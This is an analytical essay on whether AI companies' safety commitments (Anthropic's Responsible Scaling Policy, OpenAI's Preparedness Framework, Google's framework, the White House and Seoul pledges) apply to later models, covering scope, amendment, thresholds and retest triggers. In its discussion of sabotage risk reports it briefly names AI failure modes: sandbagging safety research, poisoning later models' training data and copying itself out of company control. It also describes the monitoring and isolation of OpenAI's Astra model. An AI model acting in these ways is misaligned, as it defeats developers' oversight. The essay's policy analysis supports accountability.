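# Do AI Companies' Safety Commitments Carry Over to Future Models?

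## What AI companies promise, and how a promise can miss the next model

AI companies publish commitments about how they will test and protect their models and decide who may use them. They usually write these commitments with the current model in mind, but they replace that model within months, so a commitment's value depends largely on whether it also applies to later models.

The AI company Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In its *System Card* (2025), which describes the model and its tests, the company promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy that the reports were meant to satisfy, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

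In a sabotage risk report, Anthropic assesses how likely a model is to take harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the rewritten policy tied the reports to a new, higher capability level. Readers therefore had to work out how much of the earlier promise still applied to the next Claude model.

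### Models, versions and generations

A large language model is a file of numbers called weights. A company produces the weights by pretraining the model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tuning it, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers save and test copies along the way, called snapshots, so even one named model is a set of closely related versions, and the public uses only one of them. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.5, including "helpful-only" ones without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the company used the best score from any snapshot in its assessment.

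A version is a release with its own name or number, such as Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. A fine-tuned variant is an existing version with extra training for some purpose or customer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed variants separately from the main model, including an Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and a line called Claude Gov. A generation is a group of versions that the company presents as one step forward, though they can differ a good deal in capability. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together, for example, and described Opus as generally more capable. A setting changes how a version runs without changing its weights. Users of Opus 4.5, for instance, can switch on longer reasoning or adjust its "effort".

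No industry standard defines these terms. The company chooses a model's name and version number, and so decides whether the public sees a new generation or a small update.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a general Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new release, so several models may share one report. The policy also changes often. Version 3.4 is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth since February 2026.

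A successor model is any model that a company releases or uses internally after the one for which it first made a commitment. Lawyers also use "successor" for a company that merges with or takes over another, and ask whether it inherits the other company's promises. With a successor model, the company that made the commitment stays the same and only the model changes.

### Where the promises appear

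AI companies make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, their standing policies on severe risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. All twelve frameworks included some safeguards on deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve also included provisions for updating the framework itself.

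The commitments vary as much in the strength of their wording as in their content. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" a named set of protections against the misuse of models for weapons, but describes the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". All of these are commitments in the broad sense of published statements in which a company binds itself to a practice, but some give readers much stronger reason than others to expect the practice to continue with the next model.

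Usage policies and licences mostly set duties for the user. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a company's models and what extra care they must take in high-risk settings. Where a company lets others download a model's weights, a licence sets similar terms and comes with that particular set of files. The company's own promise, which is largely implicit, is to keep these rules in force and act on violations.

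A release restriction limits who can access a model, or on what terms. In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan to give ordinary users the standard safeguards, while a partner could get adjusted ones after the company had vetted the partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its planned use. The version 3.4 policy puts this into practice with exemptions for trusted users from the automatic filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. Because such terms depend on what a particular model can do, a company has reason to set them again at each launch.

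Companies have also made joint pledges to governments. OpenAI presented its 2023 framework partly as a way of meeting the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House that July. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's count of twelve published frameworks means that at least eight of the twenty companies had not published one by the end of 2025. What the Seoul pledge requires for a given model depends largely on the framework each company then wrote.

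Some of these documents now have legal counterparts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, is the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI keeps it alongside the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

### The if-then rule

Most safety frameworks rest on conditional commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form as a rule that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. A complete rule needs a capability threshold (a defined level of dangerous ability), a test for whether a model has reached it, a safeguard the company must then apply, and a consequence if the safeguard is not ready, usually a halt to release or further development.

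OpenAI applied a rule of this kind in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

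OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra. In response, OpenAI isolated the environments in which it tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and monitored all its work as an agent. The company also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

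On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold and that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the workloads it covered. OpenAI had also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September.

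In this case, a promise did carry over to a later model. OpenAI had written the rule about sixteen months earlier, and didn't have to extend it to Astra because the rule applies to any model with a given ability. The case is limited as evidence because OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, interpreted the results, chose the safeguards, and reported all of this itself.

OpenAI had also changed the threshold before Astra arrived. Its 2023 framework defined the Critical level for cybersecurity as building such exploits "across all software projects", a far higher bar than the revised standard of many well-defended systems. Both versions also let a model reach Critical through new kinds of attack. The revision made it easier for a model to count as Critical, so in this case the company had tightened its promise. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework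 again, so a different rule may apply to Astra's successor.

### Scope, interpretation, amendment and breach

Suppose a company promises to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before release, and its next model comes into use without such a test. The promise may not cover the model because it is small and was never at the frontier (scope). The model may be powerful but available only to the company's own staff, and the company may read "release" as release to the public (interpretation). Or the company may have removed the testing requirement from its policy a month earlier (amendment). The company has breached its promise only if it skipped the test while the promise was unchanged and covered the model on any fair reading.

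This difference determines what a critic can fairly accuse the company of. If the company changed the wording, or the wording never applied to the new model, it can truthfully say that it kept to its policy, even though the new model lacks a protection the public had expected. If the company relied on its own interpretation of the wording, the critic has to show that the interpretation was a bad one.

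Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose certain risks, from misalignment or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. An internal successor that is no more dangerous than the last model doesn't have to be covered, and few people would object to that. Scope is the easiest of the gaps to see in advance, because a careful reader can find the limit on the day the policy is published.

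Interpretation is harder to see. The same clause depends on the word "significantly" and on the company's own determination, so the company decides whether a model near the line is covered. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out, responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Outsiders may never hear of these calls. One became public in October 2024 only because Anthropic chose to report it in a review of its first year under the policy. The company had replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, although on one reading it needed to amend the policy first. It believed the new tests were stronger, and they may well have been, but its practice still departed from the policy's text.

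When a company amends a commitment, readers can see what changed if it publishes both versions. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe, as one of four categories of risk, and it allowed itself to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* and said it would handle the risk through its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI broke no rule by making this change, but a model launched in 2024 had to pass a persuasion threshold under the framework that no longer applied to a model launched a year later.

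Readers can easily mistake a revisable policy for a fixed one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that although the company had always been able to revise the document, it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

A company's own checks are designed to detect breaches of its policy. Anthropic keeps a channel through which staff can report noncompliance, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Neither is designed to catch a model that the policy doesn't cover or a safeguard that the company has already removed from it.

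The 2024 review found that some of Anthropic's tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that one round of evaluations had finished three days after the policy's three-month interval ended. Anthropic acknowledged that the delay fell short of the letter of its requirements, though it also called the definition of the interval ambiguous. It then clarified the definition and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing, so the same delay would have been within the rules for the next model.

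## What a promise attaches to: a named model, a class of models, a capability, a date or the company

The object of a promise about AI models is the thing to which the company ties the promised practice. Suppose a company promises to let outside experts test its models for dangerous abilities. It could promise this for Claude Opus 4.5 (a named model), for every frontier model (a class), or for any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon (a capability). It could also promise it for all models released before the end of 2027 (a date), or promise to employ outside testers for as long as it builds AI (the company itself). These promises may lead to the same tests at first, but what they require differs once a stronger model appears.

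### A named model

A promise about a named model is the easiest to check and the first to expire. Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.5 under its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against theft of the model's weights and misuse of the model for weapons. That decision did not cover Opus 4.6, so the company had to decide again.

The safety arguments behind such decisions also become outdated. In its *2025 pilot risk report*, Anthropic studied the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which its findings would also cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met those conditions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 relies partly on experience with Opus 4.5, a similar but somewhat less capable model that had been widely used without signs of hidden harmful goals. Anthropic warned that this kind of argument could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe.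 METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the claims in a broader Anthropic report from the same month cover Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they do not extend to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

### A class defined by comparison

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* says that commitments mentioning particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives the example of models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan, the image generator DALL-E 2 and any other model then released.

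This limit affects five of the eight commitments: testing, securing unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made images and sound, and reporting publicly on each model. The other three don't depend on which model a company is building. They concern sharing information, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in September 2023. Their version has a different scope clause, which covers a new model only if it is more powerful overall than the signing company's own "current most advanced model". Both clauses depend on the word "current", which could mean current at signing or current whenever the next model comes out.

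A made-up score for each model's power makes the readings easier to compare. At signing, the industry frontier is 100, the score of the leading company's best model. A lagging company's best model scores 60. The two companies then release four models in the order shown.

| New model and its score | July clause, fixed at signing | July clause, moving with time | September clause, fixed at signing | September clause, moving with time |
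|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging company's next flagship, 90 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Leading company's next flagship, 200 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Leading company's cheaper model, 140 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Lagging company's later flagship, 130 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

If the frontier in the July 2023 promise moves as models improve, a company has no duty to test its models while a rival is ahead, even if it used to lead. This holds even when its models are far stronger than those that set the frontier in 2023. If the frontier stays fixed at its 2023 level, the promise covers a growing share of new models, and eventually almost all of them.

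Whether the clause covers Claude Sonnet 5 depends on the reading. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 and reported that it did not advance the company's capability frontier, because the Opus and Mythos models were more capable. On the fixed reading, the clause covers Sonnet 5, since it is surely more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models of July 2023. On the moving reading, the clause can't cover it, because a model less capable than others from the same company can't lead the industry. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 anyway, under its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

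The fixed reading fits the July text better, because the named models tie the frontier to a particular date. Even under this reading, companies wouldn't have to test every small update, since the testing and reporting commitments apply only to "major" or "significant" public releases. The September clause names no models, so the moving reading is more natural there. It also does less harm there, because it compares each company's models only with that company's own. But it still leaves out cheaper models, and it's unclear what it requires of a company that had no model of its own when it signed.

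On any of these readings, the testing commitment applies only to public releases, so it does not cover a successor that a company uses only internally. The promise to protect unreleased weights can still cover such a model. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a 2023 commentary for GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not explained how test results would affect a decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights.

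In both rounds, the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments therefore have no fixed end date and do not depend on the government that obtained them remaining in office. Wang, Huang and colleagues noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the voluntary commitments stayed in place after President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded.

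Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

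The average score was 54 per cent (53.3 in the detailed results). OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3. Companies scored lowest on weight security, averaging 17 per cent. The detailed results also give this average as 22.9 per cent, but the individual companies' scores fit 17. Eleven companies scored zero, and the top three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators.

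A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores are therefore better evidence about disclosure than about broken promises. They also can't show whether a practice passed from one model to the next. For indicators that concern a particular model, Wang and colleagues looked only at each company's flagship at the end of 2024. They based this on the two scope clauses, but acknowledged that other models might also be in scope.

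Some high scores were also easy to get, because the promise covered a class of models that the company didn't make. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got a full score for marking AI-made images and sound, although only eight built models that produce them.

The next large set of joint promises covered a slightly wider class of models. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models, so a model that only equals the leaders is covered. But if the bar for "most advanced" rises over time, a company that stays a few months behind may never have a model in scope, as under the July clause.

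The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. They also agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future" as the science changed, and that they would publish any changes with reasons. The text describes these approaches as the ones detailed in paragraphs I to VIII. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is in paragraph IV, so, read literally, the text lets even that promise change. Only the broad outcomes, such as managing risk effectively, and the duty to explain any change in public remain fixed.

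### A date

A company can tie a promise to a date by defining the promised amount as of that date. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to dedicate to this work, over the next four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

The words "to date" matter a good deal. Let C be the computing capacity that OpenAI had secured in July 2023, so that the pledge is worth 0.2C. If the company's total capacity triples each year, then after t years it is 3ᵗ × C, and the pledged share of the total is:

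0.2C ÷ (3ᵗ × C) = 0.2 ÷ 3ᵗ

If OpenAI's computing capacity tripled every year, a fifth of its 2023 capacity would be 6.7 per cent of the total after one year, 2.2 per cent after two and 0.7 per cent after three. At that rate, a promise of 20 per cent of each year's capacity would have provided 27 times as much computing by the third year. The tripling is only an assumption, but any fast growth would also shrink the share. The pledge also left unclear how the computing would be spread over its four years. OpenAI could have met it by setting aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity for the whole period, or by using much less each year until the total reached the promised amount.

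The pledge failed before growth could dilute it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, about ten months after announcing it, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

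A promise tied to a date can also cover future models but exclude existing ones. In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework. According to the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, the draft applied only to future systems that were not yet in development. That excluded Grok 3, which xAI launched the same month. Companies rarely announce when they begin work on a model, so outsiders would have had trouble telling which release the framework covered first.

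### A capability

A promise tied to a capability can apply to a model that nobody had planned when the company made the promise, as OpenAI's rule on Critical cyber abilities did with Astra. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) worked this way more fully after their definition changed.

In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, an ASL could refer either to a model or to the protections around it, as in "ASL-2 model". In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, the term refers only to groups of safeguards. Anthropic said it wanted to match safeguards to specific abilities instead of sorting models into broad categories.

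Under the 2024 rules, Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If it was, the company had to show that the model was far enough below each capability threshold, or treat it as having crossed that threshold. Each threshold had its own required safeguards, divided into a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed the ASL-3 version of both. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher needed at least the ASL-3 security standard.

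A successor's safeguards therefore depend on what it can do, whatever its name or place in the product line. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was still under ASL-2 protections, while the more capable Opus 4.6 was under ASL-3. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not new kinds, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8.

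The redefinition made it unclear what one older promise applied to. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, explaining in its policy's changelog that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. The protections a level requires can also change. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the group of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard does not have to stop, so a later model under "ASL-3" didn't necessarily have the same protection as an earlier one.

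By version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic used the levels only to describe the protections on its existing models. It had come to regard a fixed list of controls as too rigid for future capabilities, so it instead set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. This approach can adapt to unforeseen models, but it gives outsiders less to check.

### All later models

A capability promise also depends on tests that can show whether a model has the capability. By November 2025, Anthropic was having difficulty determining whether its models could automate an entry-level researcher. The company could easily rule this out for models that scored below certain benchmark thresholds, but Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those thresholds. Anthropic still ruled it out, partly because it surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily and none believed it could do the whole job.

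If a model crossed this threshold, the policy required an argument that it was aligned or monitored well enough not to pose an unacceptable risk from misaligned goals. Anthropic decided to stop relying on the threshold, so it promised sabotage risk reports on later frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. If every such model got a report that met the policy's standard, the company would comply without having to make difficult calls about borderline models.

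This class is also defined by comparison, but with one fixed model, so it avoids the problem with "current" in the White House texts. The words "frontier" and "clearly" are still open to interpretation. When Anthropic first restated the promise in the system card for Opus 4.6, it wrote of "all future models" exceeding Opus 4.5. On 10 February 2026 it corrected this to "all future frontier models", to match the original wording. Adding "frontier" could exempt a cheaper model that exceeds Opus 4.5 but is less capable than Anthropic's best.

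On the same day, shortly after the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic published the promised report. It covers eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as holding back effort in safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's control. The public had the model before the report, but this did not break the promise, which had set no deadline.

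Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed what the promise attached to by introducing regular Risk Reports. Anthropic described the first as an assessment of its activities as a whole rather than of a single model. Between reports, version 3.0 required Anthropic to discuss a new public model only if the company determined that it was "significantly more capable" than the models in the latest report. Under version 3.4, Anthropic compares the new model with all models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. The baseline now moves forward with each analysis, whereas under the earlier promise it would have stayed at Opus 4.5.

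The difference affects models such as Opus 5, which came out after the period covered by Anthropic's second Risk Report. That report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If Opus 5 is a frontier model and clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the November 2025 promise would have required a sabotage report for it. Under the newer rules, Anthropic can wait until the next Risk Report to cover Opus 5, with at most a shorter analysis required in the meantime.

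The new arrangement is broader in other ways. The Risk Reports address chemical and biological weapons and automated research as well as sabotage, and they include the company's safeguards. Anthropic also still writes about single models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, is about Claude Mythos Preview, the kind of model that the Opus 4.5 promise was meant to cover.

A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, disputes the timing of even this report. It argues that Anthropic's launch partners had the model well before 7 April, so the company owed the discussion sooner. Version 3.0 of the policy required the discussion when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model, so the complaint depends largely on whether access for a small group of outside organisations counts as public. The Opus 4.5 promise did not include the word "publicly". Version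 3.4 doesn't mention that promise, so it is unclear whether Anthropic considers it replaced or still in force.

Anthropic made a simpler promise about later models in the same month as the Opus 4.5 pledge. It said it would preserve the weights of all models it had released to the public, and of all models it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise still holds when a stronger model replaces an old one, and that is when it starts to matter, because the company might otherwise delete the old weights. Deciding whether the promise applies doesn't require measuring a capability, and the only unclear point is what counts as significant internal use. The promise is modest because Anthropic can keep the files without letting anyone use the model.

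### The company itself

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, before it had released the first GPT model. It promised to stop competing with another project, and start assisting it, if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise is about the company's conduct and mentions no model, so it applies whatever models OpenAI releases later.

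It is difficult to know when the promise applies. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical condition would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would have to judge those odds itself, along with its rival's values and attitude to safety, when it had the most to lose by stopping. It's hard to think of evidence that would force the company to admit the condition had been met.

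Anthropic has similarly tied some of its conduct to its competitors. In version 3.4 of its policy, which no longer contains its earlier unconditional commitment to pause, the company promises to delay development as needed in certain situations. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead. A rival's progress can therefore end the duty, even if Anthropic's next model is more dangerous than its last. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether such a situation has arisen.

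### Clear promises and lasting ones

A company that wants to make a clear promise will tend to tie it to something narrow, such as one model or the computing power it has today, and the promise will be out of date within a few releases. A promise about something broader, such as frontier AI in general or the company's conduct towards rivals, can last for decades, but the company has to decide at each step what the promise requires.

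Most safety promises require difficult judgements, such as whether a risk is acceptable, and a wide scope usually makes them vague. The promise to preserve model weights is an exception. It is broad but still fairly clear, because storing a file takes no judgement. A fixed baseline, such as "more capable than Opus 4.5", makes other promises somewhat clearer. People can apply it without first agreeing on where the frontier is, though they may still argue over whether a changed model is a new one. But the class of models above the baseline grows with every generation, which adds to the work of keeping the promise each year and gives the company a stronger reason to replace it. Anthropic published one report under its fixed baseline before it adopted a moving one.

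## When a changed model counts as a new one

A promise to test every new model depends on a rule for telling a new model from an update. AI companies constantly change their models by adding training, making smaller and cheaper copies, and letting a model think for longer before it answers. They don't run a full set of tests for dangerous abilities after every change, because the tests are slow. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish one round within about a month. So companies set a reassessment trigger, the amount or kind of change that obliges them to test a model again.

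Most triggers require a company to retest a model once it improves by a certain amount over an older model, the baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether the company ever has to test again.

### Google's two-part test

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A Gemini model can therefore go through many rounds of later training, and several names, without counting as a new one.

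Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it fully assesses how close the model is to each of the framework's capability thresholds. It may skip this assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable.

Later versions of the same model go through a shorter procedure. When Google finishes a round of further training, it compares the result with the last version that had a full assessment. It considers the new version's origin and size, the kinds of input it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run a light version of its tests for dangerous abilities. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its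 reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The condition about belief avoids requiring a full assessment when a model improves in ways that don't make it more dangerous. A model that has become much better at translation, for example, may be no more useful to someone building a weapon. But the condition also makes the duty to test depend on what Google expects the test to show. Google's example of a material increase is a version that reaches a critical threshold the previous version had not, and the full assessment is the main way to find that out. The light tests help, but they are optional. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical ones, to warn it that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

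### Anthropic's number and its replacement

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic used two numerical thresholds to decide whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky areas had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would improve them, or if six months' worth of better fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. If a model met neither threshold, Anthropic did not have to test it further, although its Responsible Scaling Officer could still order more testing.

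Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computing power used in training and how efficiently it is used. A model has K times the effective compute of a baseline if it performs as well on the chosen tasks as the baseline would have with K times the training computation. If a company doubles the computation and finds algorithms that make each unit of it twice as useful, effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4, which is enough to reach Anthropic's trigger.

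Anthropic defined the measure for pretrained models and called the best way to calculate it an open research question. It had no comparable measure for gains made after pretraining through fine-tuning, better prompts or software that helps a model use tools. For these gains, it used the number of months elapsed. This part of the rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, so Anthropic could have to retest a model with unchanged weights because people had since learned to get more out of it.

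Anthropic no longer uses either number. In version 3.4 of its policy, the trigger is that a model is "significantly more capable", but the policy does not define "significantly". The trigger now requires Anthropic to publish an analysis rather than test the model. The regular Risk Reports must still include evaluations of every public model, however little it has changed, so the new trigger weakens testing less than it might seem.

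Outsiders could never check the fourfold figure, since Anthropic measured effective compute itself. They had a better chance of checking whether it met its testing deadlines. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, which it could do because the rule set a specific deadline. It's hard to imagine a similar admission under a rule that relies on the word "significantly", which sets no exact limit.

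### OpenAI's distance from a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses that threshold's risks. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal account of the protections against a given risk and how well they work. The framework's trigger does not involve comparing the deployment with a baseline model.

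OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the rule covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, such as its o1 and o3 models
- any system acting as an agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights, if the change makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
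- an incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework covers a model. The 2023 version of the framework had also called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled.

A rule based on thresholds concentrates testing on the models closest to being dangerous, so a small improvement just below the threshold requires a new assessment but a large one far below it does not. To decide whether a model needs an assessment, however, OpenAI must first estimate how close the model is to the threshold, which is what the assessment would measure. It limits the work this takes by running automated tests on every covered model and reserving slower methods, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, for models whose results warrant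 them.

OpenAI has a separate trigger for models covered by the European Union's AI Act. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company will update its report on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Those grounds could come from further training, new uses or a serious incident. Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can decide against an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI can therefore skip this update for a model that people are still using because it plans to release a successor, and the framework does not cover what happens if the successor is late.

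### Three doublings

The choice of baseline matters when a company promises a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Suppose the company fully assesses Model A and then releases models B, C and D, each with twice the effective compute of the one before.

| Model | Effective compute (A = 1) | Baseline: the previous model | Baseline: the last model assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
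| B | 2 | 2 × B's predecessor A, no test | 2 × A, no test |
| C | 4 | 2 × C's predecessor B, no test | 4 × A, full test |
| D | 8 | 2 × D's predecessor C, no test | 2 × C, no test |

If the company compares each model with its immediate predecessor, it never has to test again. Model D has eight times the effective compute of the only model the company has assessed. After ten doublings, a model would have 1,024 times as much, and the company would still have kept its promise. If the company instead compares each model with the last one it assessed, it must test C, and then the model after D.

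Suppose each release multiplies effective compute by g, and the company must test a model when its effective compute is at least T times the baseline. If the baseline is the previous model, the company has to test only if g is at least T. If the baseline is the last assessed model, it has to test at the nth release after that model, where n is the smallest whole number for which gⁿ ≥ T. If g is 1.5 and T is 4, then n is 4, since 1.5³ is about 3.4 and 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. Smaller increases per release delay the test but can't prevent it, and the company never releases an unassessed model with four or more times the effective compute of the last one it assessed.

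Anthropic's 2024 policy and Google's current framework both compare a new model with the last fully assessed one, so neither company could avoid testing just by improving its models in small steps. Anthropic's current baseline is weaker because an analysis in a system card, even a short one, is enough to move it. Since Anthropic publishes system cards with its new models, the baseline may in practice be the immediate predecessor, as in the column where no model is ever tested. Each system card still gives the public some analysis, and the next Risk Report must cover B, C and D together.

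For OpenAI, B needs an assessment if A is just below the threshold. If A is far below it, perhaps none of the three does.

### Fine-tunes, smaller copies, longer thinking and internal use

Effective compute works well as a measure when a company trains and releases a bigger model. But many changes are of other kinds, which the rules handle less well.

Under Google's definition, a fine-tune normally counts as the same model as the original and needs a full assessment only if both conditions hold. OpenAI says in a footnote that if it fine-tunes a model it has found to be below the High threshold, the new version will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The company had earlier promised more testing of fine-tuned versions, but dropped that commitment without announcing it. If OpenAI starts letting customers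 fine-tune a model, however, the model can come back under the framework even though its weights haven't changed.

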